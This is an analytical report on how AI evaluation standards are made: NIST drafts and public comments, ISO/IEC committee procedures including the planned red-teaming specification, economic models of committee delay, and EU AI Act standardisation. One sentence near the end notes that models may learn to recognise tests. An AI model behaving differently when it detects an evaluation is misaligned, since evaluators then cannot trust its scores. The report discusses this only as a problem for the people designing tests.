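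For example, suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks on average. The predictable one always completes the same seven tasks out of ten and fails the other three. The erratic one has a 70% chance of completing each task on every run. In a single run both will probably score about 70%, and the tester can't tell them apart. After five runs, though, the predictable agent will have completed the same seven tasks every time. The erratic one has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of completing any particular task all five times, so on average it will do so for fewer than two tasks out of ten. A company could avoid giving the predictable agent the three tasks it fails, but the erratic one might fail any task.

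The researchers divide reliability into four parts:

- Consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: whether it copes with changes such as a reworded request or a failed connection.
- Predictability: whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: how much damage its failures do.

They wanted NIST to treat these as separate objectives alongside capability, and to make repeated runs a basic requirement of the protocol. NIST had presented the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

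The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary and note that they used a limited set of benchmarks. Newer models may also behave differently, but the point that average accuracy can conceal erratic behaviour doesn't depend on which models they tested.

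The main difficulty with their proposal is cost. The team ran each task five times, which makes an evaluation roughly five times as expensive, and rewording the prompts or simulating faults adds to that. A large developer can afford this more easily than a small independent evaluator can. NAAIMES, whose guide is for such evaluators, leaves open whether cheaper versions count as good practice.

Two of the researchers' other requests would take less work. They found that wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, distorted their measure of predictability by making confident, correct agents look overconfident, so they wanted NIST to add a warning about this to its advice on debugging. They also supported releasing transcripts. When they used a language model to check transcripts against fixed rules, they found that the most common violation was incorrect charges and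 refunds, which the final accuracy scores would not have shown.

The Princeton University researchers also suggested that reliability thresholds could inform decisions about deploying AI, as in aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target before it enters service. Adopting such thresholds would bring NIST closer to setting pass marks, which it has avoided so far.

#### Discrimination and sector-specific tests

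The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), writing for a coalition of 18 civil rights and civil society organisations, had tried out the draft on language models that recommend houses to buyers. It tested for racial bias and for "steering", or guiding people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) concludes that the most consequential decisions come at the start, when the evaluator defines what to measure. An evaluator can run a test perfectly and still miss discrimination that nobody planned to look for.

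The coalition asked NIST to add tests for disparate treatment, in which a model gives different outputs for the same input depending on a person's protected class, and for disparate impact, in which outcomes differ between groups. It also wanted stricter advice for systems used in areas such as housing, lending, employment and criminal justice. It asked NIST to put money and staff into public benchmarks for these systems, arguing that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect this kind of discrimination.

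Editing AI 800-2 would not be enough to meet several of these requests. NIST can recommend a test for discriminatory lending, but someone still has to build it. The coalition also wanted some items to be mandatory, but a voluntary guideline can't impose requirements.

NFHA also reported two practical problems that matter just as much in testing frontier models. When its staff checked the raw data by hand, they found invented answers and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The second problem was that a company might withdraw the language model that graded the answers. Without that model, an evaluator can't score new systems exactly as it scored old ones, even with the same test questions. The coalition wanted evaluators to have a documented plan for replacing it.

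In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons, a smaller commenter, said it expected benchmark scores to play a growing part in certification, legal compliance and insurance. It therefore asked NIST to cover evaluations done for certification and to keep in mind readers without technical training.

### Tracing a comment's influence

Although CAISI warned that emails might be subject to public disclosure, it said it did not plan to publish the feedback on AI 800-2. Commenters may therefore be franker than they would be in a public docket, but they can't count on privacy.

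This makes influence hard to trace. The comments that are easy to find are the ones that commenters posted themselves. For example, the privacy group EPIC posted *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a coalition letter it had signed. Universities and campaign groups have much more reason to publicise their comments than a company that asked CAISI to delete a burdensome practice. The comments described above may therefore give a misleading picture of what CAISI received.

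If the final version recommends several runs per task, the Princeton researchers could fairly say they had asked for this, but no outsider could tell whether a large developer had opposed it. If the final version dropped a practice, there might be no public argument against that practice. Someone could ask the government for the emails, but that would take more effort than opening a public docket.

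NIST has no single policy on publishing comments. For the second draft of AI 800-1, it accepted comments through a numbered public docket as well as by email, and for the request on AI agents, it promised to post all relevant comments. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST's announcement of AI 200-2, says only that NIST "may release comments". In all these cases, it would help to have a short table of commenters' main requests and NIST's response to each, which wouldn't have to identify who made them.

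### Uplift, and a benchmark made outside the drafts

When CAISI released AI 800-2, it expected to write further guidelines for other types of evaluation. Almost ten months later, the renamed centre published draft guidelines on uplift, SP 2400-801, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A typical study gives the same task to two groups, one with the model and the other with only ordinary resources such as internet search, and compares how well they do. Governments worry that a model would let a novice do something dangerous, and an uplift study tests this more directly than a benchmark does. It also takes longer, because the researchers have to recruit people and wait for them to finish.

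The comment period is 50% longer than the one for AI 800-2. If NIST then works as fast as it did between the two drafts of AI 800-1, a revised text would appear around mid-May 2027.

The centre has also helped to produce a specific test without going through public drafts. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions from Scale AI, a company that evaluates models. The answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the questions right on average, and the best got about 67%. Models often answered questions even after identifying them as potentially dangerous.

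DualChem is a specific test with a scoring rule, which AI 800-2 does not provide. Scale presents it partly as a way to study how much a novice could gain from a model. Measuring that gain requires a study of human participants, because benchmark scores alone are not enough.

Scale keeps the data private so that developers can't train their models on it. The public therefore can't check the questions as it can check a draft guideline, and has to rely on the experts who wrote and reviewed them. This route wasn't especially quick either, since the benchmark came out more than a year and a half after the partnership began in February 2025.

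### The TEVV-Athlon framework

AI 200-2 sets out a four-stage framework for designing an evaluation to suit a particular organisation. By the end, the organisation has its own "TEVV-Athlon" (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation). This is a set of Events and Tools that produce data on what NIST calls Blocks, each of which relates to something the organisation wants to measure.

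A hospital considering an AI assistant for writing notes, for example, might want to measure both its accuracy and the time it saves doctors, and would choose suitable exercises for each. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". The hospital gets an evaluation that fits its needs, but another hospital may find the results hard to use. A method for customising tests is of limited help for frontier models, because governments want to compare results between developers.

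### The zero drafts pilot

All four documents are guidelines that NIST itself would issue. With its zero drafts pilot, which has had a web page since 4 March 2025, the agency is trying to speed up formal standards as well. A zero draft is a draft standard that NIST prepares with public input and then offers to an SDO as a starting text. The process has five steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks which to prioritise, how to define them and what material to use.
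2. For each topic it selects, it publishes a concept paper or outline.
3. After more input, it writes an initial draft of the standard.
4. It revises the draft, if necessary several times.
5. It submits the result to an SDO as a proposal for a new project.

NIST picked two topics, documentation and TEVV, and adjusted them to reduce overlap with existing standards projects. It set aside two others, the terminology of AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content.

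The draft on documentation is the furthest along. NIST released its initial public draft, with templates for describing models and datasets, in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) said NIST still planned to submit it to an SDO. The text on testing was still an outline at the end of July. Neither had reached an SDO by then, and there is no sign that either had by December.

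#### What the testing standard would contain

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) is the outline for the TEVV topic. It proposes a general framework with common definitions. Testing methods would appear only in an appendix, because NIST thinks the field is changing too quickly for anyone to standardise the technical details.

The definitions would clear up some confusion. Evaluation is the broadest term and covers any documented way of determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a system matches its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A supplier could verify that an AI system does what the contract describes, and the customer could still find in validation that it doesn't help the business.

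The outline also covers the limits of evaluation. Results hold only for a certain time and often give likelihoods instead of definite answers. Developers may understand a model well without knowing how it will be used, while the customers who know how they will use it don't understand the model. NIST wants users of the standards to consider these limits when setting objectives and to explain the limits to whoever receives the results.

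NIST would send the finished text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. The committee would have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it before the usual drafting and ballots could begin. NIST expects that from then on it will have no more influence than any other contributor to a national body.

#### Its relation to AI 200-2

The planned testing standard and AI 200-2 overlap substantially. Both start from an organisation's objectives and help it choose methods, without prescribing a particular test. NIST asked readers of AI 200-2 to comment on its definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which are central to the planned standard's outline.

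When NIST announced AI 200-2, it did not mention the zero draft or explain whether one text would feed into the other. Eight days earlier, it still listed the testing standard as a separate project. NIST may intend to reuse the comments on AI 200-2 for the testing standard. Otherwise, the same experts will have to comment twice, and NIST risks producing two frameworks with slightly different definitions.

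#### NIST's case for the pilot

NIST started the project because people repeatedly told it that AI standards need to come out quickly and need contributions from many people who don't usually take part in standards work. Those two needs are hard to meet together. NIST's theory is that a committee will reach agreement sooner if it starts with a thorough draft that already reflects a wide range of views.

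The dates so far don't support the claim about speed. NIST took about 16 months from the launch of the pilot to the first full draft on documentation. It promised to consider input received by 12 September 2025 for its initial draft on testing, but had not published that draft more than ten months later. All of this comes before the formal process, in which a committee can still rewrite the text.

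It is too early to call the pilot a failure, though. Committees also spend time collecting material and writing first drafts, so some of those 16 months may replace time they would have spent anyway. Checking this would require comparing a committee that started from a zero draft with one that didn't, which will be possible only once an SDO has taken up a zero draft.

The case for broader participation is stronger. Anyone can email comments to NIST without joining a national committee, and organisations can host listening sessions for people who would rather speak than write. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which commented on the testing outline, wanted frameworks that stay agile and reflect how businesses operate. But once an SDO takes over, people who contributed only at this stage have no say unless they join the committee work that the pilot had let them avoid.

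## Stages, votes and causes of delay in formal consensus

Even a thorough text, such as NIST's planned zero draft on testing, enters ISO and IEC as a proposal. AI proposals go to SC 42, where each country has one vote and companies have none. A developer that wants to change a draft has to work through a national body, for instance by supplying one of that body's experts.

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for ISO and IEC committees, sets out the procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026). The 2026 edition is the first with a single set of procedures for both organisations.

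### From proposal to publication

| Stage | Document | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts write a text until they agree on it | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment on the technical content | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
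| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | All national bodies vote on a fixed text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

A committee can begin earlier with a preliminary item, which suits technologies too immature to have target dates. ISO and IEC cancel the item if it hasn't become a proposal within 24 months.

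National bodies can propose a standard, and so can certain non-profit organisations with a formal link to the committee, but a company can't. The proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members that vote, P-members being the national bodies that have undertaken to participate actively in the committee. At least five P-members must also name experts to do the work, or four if the committee has 16 or fewer. If only a few countries have the necessary knowledge, the committee can ask permission to start with fewer P-members naming experts. That exception could matter for frontier models, since few countries have laboratories that build them.

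The experts write the working draft, and the national bodies then comment on a committee draft. ISO/IEC treat the committee draft stage as the main stage for settling technical disagreements. The committee must respond to every comment and may circulate several drafts before moving on. It can skip the stage if the experts already agree.

The chair decides when the committee has reached consensus. If an important part of the interests concerned keeps up an objection at minuted meetings, the chair must try in good faith to resolve it. If that fails, the chair can record the opposition and carry on, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", although the objectors may appeal. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members is enough. These rules require less agreement than the near-unanimity that Hallensleben describes, but a chair still has good reason to be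 cautious, because a minority that loses the argument in committee can vote against the draft later.

Voting and comment periods take up little of the total time. After a proposal passes, they total 26 weeks if each happens once and nobody extends them. ISO/IEC also allow 4 weeks to compile the comments, 16 to submit the enquiry draft, 16 to prepare the final text, 12 to circulate it and 6 to publish. If everyone used the full allowance, the process would take 80 weeks, or about a year and a half. Any time beyond that is spent writing, meeting and disagreeing.

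### How committees count votes and answer objections

An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The same thresholds apply to the final draft. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.

Suppose 30 P-members vote on a draft, 21 for and 9 against. The draft has 70% support and passes the first test, but it fails the second because 30% of the votes are negative. If ten other national bodies had also voted in favour, only 9 of 40 votes would be negative, and the draft would pass. It would also pass if two of the nine opponents had given no technical reasons, because 7 of the 28 remaining votes would be negative, which is exactly a quarter.

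A national body that finds a draft unacceptable has to vote against it and give technical reasons. It can't vote in favour on condition that the committee changes the text. If the reasons aren't clearly technical, the committee's manager has to contact the national body within two weeks, and the technical management board deals with cases they can't settle.

The working group then goes through the comments at a meeting. Suppose a country votes against a draft on red-teaming because it has no rule for when testers may stop. The group can add one, adopt part of the country's suggestion, or reject it and give reasons. Within 12 weeks of the vote, the secretariat must circulate a report with the result, the chair's decision and a response to each comment. If two or more P-members disagree with the chair's decision within eight weeks, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting.

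ISO/IEC expect committees to make "every attempt" to resolve negative votes, but a draft that has met both thresholds can go ahead even if the objector is still unhappy. Accommodating the objector also takes time. A committee that makes no technical changes after a successful enquiry can publish at once, but one that adds the stopping rule has to hold another ballot, which lasts six weeks for a final draft or eight weeks for a revised enquiry draft.

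If the enquiry fails, the committee can revise the draft and hold another vote, go back to the committee stage, turn the text into a technical specification or cancel the project. No technical changes are possible after the final ballot, and any comments are held until the next review.

### Deadlines and reviews

Until the 2026 edition, committees chose a timetable for each project. In JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, the tracks were 18, 24 and 36 months to publication (ISO/IEC, 2024). The enquiry draft had to be ready 12 months before the track ended, so a committee on the 18-month track had six months to write it. A committee running late could submit its text if the text was mature, publish a technical specification instead, cancel the project, or ask for one extension of up to nine months. If it did none of these, the project lapsed.

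The 2026 edition has no tracks. Committees still set target dates, but ISO/IEC now cancel any project that hasn't reached the final approval stage after 36 months. They also cancel an International Standard project that hasn't reached enquiry after 30 months. The committee for an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months.

A project can be slow even when it doesn't involve a new technology. ISO/TC 154's *ISO 7372 development timeline* (2024) describes the revision of an existing directory of data elements for trade. The project began on 6 November 2023 with a 24-month schedule. By the following February its leader thought this was too short, and the committee extended it to 36 months. Under the new plan, the committee draft would go out almost 16 months after the start, the enquiry would follow seven months later, and publication would come in November 2026. Most of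 the extra year was for a working group to finish the text.

The 2026 rules exclude from the time limit the time a committee spends on interlaboratory testing, where several laboratories try the same method to see whether their results agree. This may be useful for AI evaluation because a committee could check whether different testers get the same score for the same model without running out of time, although users would have to wait longer for the document.

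Published documents also need periodic review. Each one has a "stability date", and ISO/IEC expect it to stay unchanged until then. For the first edition of a standard or technical specification, this date can be up to five years away. The committee then decides whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. Each confirmation can extend the stability date by up to 12 years, and there is no limit on the number of confirmations.

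A committee can review a standard early or start a revision at any time, so it doesn't have to keep an outdated test for five years. But the revision has to go through drafting and voting again. ISO/IEC's quicker procedure for corrections covers only mistakes that could make the document unsafe or lead people to apply it wrongly, so a committee can't use it to replace a benchmark that has become too easy.

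### The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI

SC 42's main work on testing is the ISO/IEC 42119 series. At least three of its parts are technical specifications, which committees use when a subject is still under development. Technical specifications don't need an enquiry. A single eight-week ballot is enough if it gets a two-thirds majority of P-members and doesn't lead to technical changes.

| Part | Subject | Known dates | Latest known position |
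|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Draft released 26 May 2025 | Published 3 November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | None | At the publication stage |
| 7 | Red-teaming | Registered 15 April 2025 | Approved work item in August 2026 |
| 8 | Generative AI systems that turn text into text | None | Approved work item in June 2026 |

Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a 34-page document that applies techniques from the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing to the stages of an AI system's life. It also shows how measures of AI performance fit into those techniques. According to ISO/IEC, the draft entered the publication stage on 5 August, so readers waited another 90 days for an essentially finished text.

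Part 3 covers formal methods (mathematical checks against a specification), simulation and evaluation frameworks. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that makes AI benchmarks, reports that Parts 2 and 3 both cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. MLCommons has an obvious interest in these citations, but citing a benchmark as an example doesn't oblige anyone to run it, and does less harm than requiring it would when the benchmark becomes outdated.

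The parts on red-teaming and generative AI are much closer to frontier evaluation. ISO/IEC plan for Part 7 to give technology-neutral guidance on red-teaming, with definitions, ways to identify risks and routes of attack, and methods for planning and running an exercise. SC 42 is writing it with the software engineering committee. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026, 16 months after the project began. If the new 36-month limit applies, the committee has until April 2028 to bring it to a ballot.

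Singapore proposed Part 8, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. The document covers benchmarking and red-teaming of generative AI, with safety as one aspect of quality, and includes advice on analysing and documenting the results. MLCommons, which is helping to write it, says it also covers what makes a benchmark useful. In June 2026 ISO listed Part 8 at the same early stage as Part 7 and noted that a working group had prepared a draft.

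Part 8 covers systems in which a user enters text and gets text back. This excludes image generators and probably much of the risk from agents, which often do harm through what they do to files or accounts. Part 8 also builds on Part 7, which covers red teaming. The two groups can write at the same time, but if the Part 7 group changes a definition or method, the Part 8 group may have to revise its text.

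SC 42 has therefore finished general guidance on testing before the guidance that frontier evaluators need most. General guidance is easier to write because it can draw on decades of software testing. In its 2024 plan, NIST also named red-teaming as a method that might need more study, so a slow start on Part 7 isn't surprising.

### Why two rivals hold out

Economists have studied a different cause of delay, in which the participants know what they want but disagree on whose version to adopt. The simplest model is a war of attrition between two firms that back rival texts and can't merge them or pay each other. The standard is worth W to the firm whose text wins and L to the other, with W > L > 0. Both get nothing until one gives way, and they discount future gains at rate r.

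At any moment, a firm can give way and receive L. Waiting delays L, which loses the firm about rL per unit of time. But the rival might give way in the meantime, and the firm would then receive W instead of L. If the rival gives way at rate λ, the expected gain from waiting is λ(W − L) per unit of time.

In the balanced equilibrium, the gain and the cost are equal. If waiting clearly paid, both firms would wait forever, and if it clearly didn't, both would give way at once. Setting λ(W − L) equal to rL gives λ = rL/(W − L). Since either firm can end the dispute, it ends at rate 2λ, and the expected delay is 1/(2λ), or

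(W − L) / (2rL).

With a discount rate of 10% a year and L = 1, the average delay is one year for a prize of W = 1.2 and two and a half years for W = 1.5. In the second case, the firms have about a 30% chance of still being deadlocked after three years, even though both would be better off with either text than with none.

The expected loss from delay cancels out each firm's expected gain from holding out. Each firm is indifferent between waiting and giving way at the start, so its expected payoff is L, which is what it would get by giving way immediately. If the firms tossed a coin instead, each could expect (W + L)/2, which is 1.25 in the second example. Greater impatience would shorten the dispute, but each month of delay would reduce the firms' payoffs by more, so their expected payoff would still be L.

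Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner introduced this way of looking at standards committees in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988). They compared a committee with a market in which each firm adopts the technology it prefers and hopes that others will follow. The committee takes longer on average but is more likely to produce a common standard, whereas firms in the market may end up with incompatible products. When the two sides are evenly matched, an immediate random choice, like the coin toss above, beats the committee.

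Firms can also follow a leader or use converters between incompatible products, according to *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011). Converters work for plugs and file formats, but converting one safety test's score into another's is much harder if the tests measure different things.

### When delay selects the better text

Choosing between two texts by coin toss is quick but picks the worse one half the time. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2012) examines whether the delay in reaching consensus has any benefit. In its model, each firm privately knows how good its own proposal is. A winning proposal of quality q is worth Wq to its sponsor and Lq to the loser.

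Private knowledge changes who gives way first. A firm that gives way receives a share of the value of its rival's proposal, regardless of how good its own is. A firm that wins receives a share of the value of its own proposal, so it gains more when that proposal is better. The sponsor of a better proposal is therefore willing to wait longer. In the symmetric equilibrium, the firm with the worse proposal always gives way first, and the committee adopts the better one.

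How long this takes depends on what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, v = (W − L)/L, where W is the value of winning and L is the value of losing. If W is barely larger than L, v is close to zero and the firms find the better text with almost no delay. As v grows, they still find it but take longer.

Their equations can be applied to an example in which quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with W = 1.5, L = 1 and a discount rate of 10% as before. If one text has a quality of 0.4 and the other 0.9, the firm with the weaker text gives way after about ten months, and the wait produces a much better standard. The process works worst when both proposals are good. If the texts have qualities of 0.9 and 0.95, the firms hold out for more than eight years over a trivial difference.

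Farrell and Simcoe suggest bringing in a neutral participant who can't judge quality but can break a deadlock. In this example, the neutral participant should let the firms argue for about 17 months and then choose a text at random. By then, any text with a quality below 0.5 has dropped out, and further delay would do more harm than good. The stronger the vested interest, the earlier the intervention should come. Intervening would also give firms more reason to improve their proposals than an open-ended contest does, because a good text loses much of its value if it wins only after years of argument.

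ISO/IEC have nothing quite like this. The chair can declare consensus over an objection, but is supposed to judge the state of the discussion, not pick a side. The 36-month limit ends a dispute without producing a standard. Farrell and Simcoe point out in a footnote that this kind of deadline is weak because, if both sides want a standard, nothing stops them from starting again the next day.

The paper also acknowledges that firms may hold out for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. Small firms often need a common standard more urgently than large ones, so they may give in first, even if the large firm's proposal is worse. If everyone sees one company as the natural leader, the others may give way immediately, without any test of quality.

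### Evidence from the Internet Engineering Task Force

The models would matter less if real committees took years for purely technical reasons. In *Standard Setting Committees*, a draft of an article published in 2012, Simcoe (2010) tried to separate technical causes of delay from those in the models. He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the internet uses.

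Simcoe collected data on committees and proposals from 1993 to 2003, when the internet became commercial and companies sent many more people to the IETF. He measured commercial interest by the share of each committee's participants who came from the private sector, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

The IETF was also growing, and its procedures may have become slower for everyone. To separate such delays from the effect of company participation, Simcoe compared standards with IETF papers that describe new ideas without endorsing them as standards. These papers go through the same publication process, often in the same committee, but companies have little reason to fight over them. He measured how the gap in time to publication between the two types of document changed with commercial participation, to remove delays common to both. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

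Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the development of a standard. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, so commercialisation accounts for about eight extra months on a typical standard. The effect grew over time and was larger for standards closer to the applications people use, where the technology was changing faster.

Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than those from companies, so a committee without companies wouldn't necessarily be fast. Simcoe suggests that these authors were less able or less willing to make concessions.

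The comparison assumes that the two types of document would have followed the same trend if companies had not joined the committees. That could be wrong if companies joined the committees with the hardest technical problems, because difficulty may delay a standard more than a paper that nobody has to implement. The control accounts for slow paperwork better than it accounts for this difference. Still, an eight-month effect is plausible, and it is large compared with the 26 weeks of formal voting and comment periods in the ISO/IEC process.

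In Simcoe's model, it can be sensible for a committee to wait for a better proposal, because the technology improves while members talk and they can make concessions to each other. The delay becomes excessive only when members have something to fight over and concessions are difficult to make.

### Whether these models fit evaluation standards

Farrell and Simcoe focus on standards that make products compatible, though they note that committees also use consensus for standards on safety, labour and the environment. Some parts of an evaluation standard do a similar job to compatibility standards. Two organisations might each want their own test report format or benchmark to become the common one, even though both would be better off sharing either one than using two. The war of attrition model fits such a dispute quite well.

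A demanding safety test differs because the developer bears the cost and may prefer to have no standard. In the model, this makes L, the value of losing, very small. If losing is worth 0.2 and winning 1.2, with the same discount rate, the average delay is 25 years. If the standard would leave the developer worse off than the status quo, L is negative and the developer never gives way.

The ballots limit what such a company can do. It has no vote, and if 40 votes count, it would need 11 national bodies to vote against a draft and give technical reasons in order to block it. A company that mainly objects to the cost or the legal risk would have to find something wrong with the method, which usually isn't hard in a young field. Its best opportunity comes earlier, in the working group, where the experts keep drafting until they agree. The 36-month limit may help a company that wants no standard,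 because it can keep the discussion going until ISO/IEC cancel the project.

Compromise is also easier in an evaluation standard than in the simple model, where a committee must pick one option, such as a railway gauge. The committee can turn a requirement into a recommendation, or list several methods and let the user choose. Disagreement may then make the text vague rather than late. Parts 2 and 3 of ISO/IEC 42119 mention benchmarks only as examples, and NIST's outline for a testing standard puts methods in an appendix. Those choices make sense while methods are changing, but they also avoid arguments over which methods to require. They would count as successes in a study that measured only time to publication.

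There is also little reason to expect delay to improve a standard when the dispute is about values. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, both firms benefit from a better text and disagree only about which text is better. But fair-housing groups and a model developer may disagree about whether an evaluator should have to test for unequal outcomes between racial groups, and neither side would accept that the other's text is better because its sponsors were willing to argue for longer. Patience in such a dispute may simply depend on who can afford to keep sending people to meetings.

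The models also assume that all the important parties take part, but Hallensleben reported that standards work is a low priority for the large AI companies. Simcoe's estimate suggests that fewer company participants should make the process faster, all else being equal. But the leading laboratories know things about their models that other experts can't easily find out, such as which tests the models have learned to recognise. Without that knowledge, a committee could agree quickly on a poor test. The laboratories could also object through their national bodies after the experts thought they had settled the text. To avoid such late objections, ISO/IEC ask national bodies to make their positions clear early.

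None of this explains why Part 7 was still at such an early stage after 16 months, and public project pages record only the stage a text has reached. The experts may have been arguing over rival methods, waiting for research to settle, or short of time to write alongside their jobs. The cause matters to anyone who wants to speed up the work, because a neutral tie-breaker can end an argument over methods but can't help if the method doesn't exist yet or nobody has time to write the draft.

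## Laws that rely on standards not yet written

Lawmakers, customers, insurers and courts can impose consequences for ignoring a voluntary standard. If they do so before the standard is finished, companies face duties whose technical details don't exist yet. The European Union has had this problem with its AI Act since 2023, and several US states have passed laws that could create it too.

### How voluntary text gains force

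EU product law has the most formal route. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to turn a law's requirements into technical ones, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard. A company that follows the cited text gets a "presumption of conformity". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the company doesn't comply. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, which an annex lists clause by clause. Companies can ignore the standard, but they then have to show in another way that they comply.

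The EU's Court of Justice treats cited standards as part of EU law. It held in 2016 that the European Commission must monitor how the standards organisations write them, and in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read them. Drafts don't have this status. The Commission argued that the minutes and agendas of the committee writing the AI standards don't have it either, in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but in the Commission's view they have no right to see the records that would explain it.

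Other laws refer to standards more loosely. A legislature can refer to "national" or "international" standards in general and leave companies and courts to work out which ones count. It can instead name one edition of a document, which makes the duty clear but ties it to a text that may go out of date.

Buyers and insurers can make a standard binding through contracts, even if no law mentions it. A hospital could require its AI supplier to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, and a supplier that let the certificate lapse would be in breach. An insurer could make the same certificate a condition of cover. Both need a document that somebody can check without much argument, which favours standards on management over standards on how a model behaves.

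In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. A published standard gives the claimant a description of what a careful company would have done, and Wallsten and Lam expect US courts to use NIST's guidance on AI agents in this way. Following industry practice isn't a complete defence, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry didn't supply radios either. A developer that ran only an outdated standard test could lose for a similar reason if better tests were cheap and widely known.

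### The European request and its deadlines

The AI Act imposes its most detailed technical requirements on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support these requirements. Their joint committee, JTC 21, therefore started work while legislators were still changing the Act.

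The original deadline was April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat. The committee missed that date and also missed August 2025, which Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert who chairs the AIQI Consortium, gives as the scheduled date.

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission had also considered using ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard, but decided against it because the international standard and the Act have different aims and understand "risk" differently. The Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights, whereas a management standard mainly helps an organisation meet its own objectives. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new quality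 management standard.

The Commission replaced its request in the second quarter of 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were also due to apply. Even if JTC 21 had delivered the standards on the deadline, the Commission would have had no time to review them and companies no time to adopt them.

The secretariat blamed technical complexity, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and that the Commission wanted standards in areas with "no existing state of the art".

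Europe has had similar delays with older technologies. Smith points to a cement standard whose revision has gone on for more than a decade. He also describes how cybersecurity duties under the Radio Equipment Directive were approaching without harmonised standards. Using such standards is optional, but without them nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessment instead of checking their own products, until the Commission cited the standards in 2025.

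### The shortcut of October 2025

Between 14 and 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two changes meant to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally write the text, would receive these drafts "for information and final comments". Each draft would then go to a public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and anyone can submit comments through those bodies.

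If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would also skip the formal vote that usually follows. JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, and start on that version immediately after publication.

#### The argument about consensus

Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025) by the law firm CMS. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, some of the subjects on which agreement had been hardest. In an opinion piece for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Peter Brown objected that a smaller and less accountable group would now lead the work. He also warned that standards written without an open process could conflict with World Trade Organization guidelines on barriers to trade.

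Supporters thought the measures reasonably balanced urgency and transparency. CEN and CENELEC pointed out that the enquiry stayed open to all national members and stakeholders, and said the measures were temporary. They had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups. The alternative at the time was a law that would start to apply in ten months without any harmonised standards.

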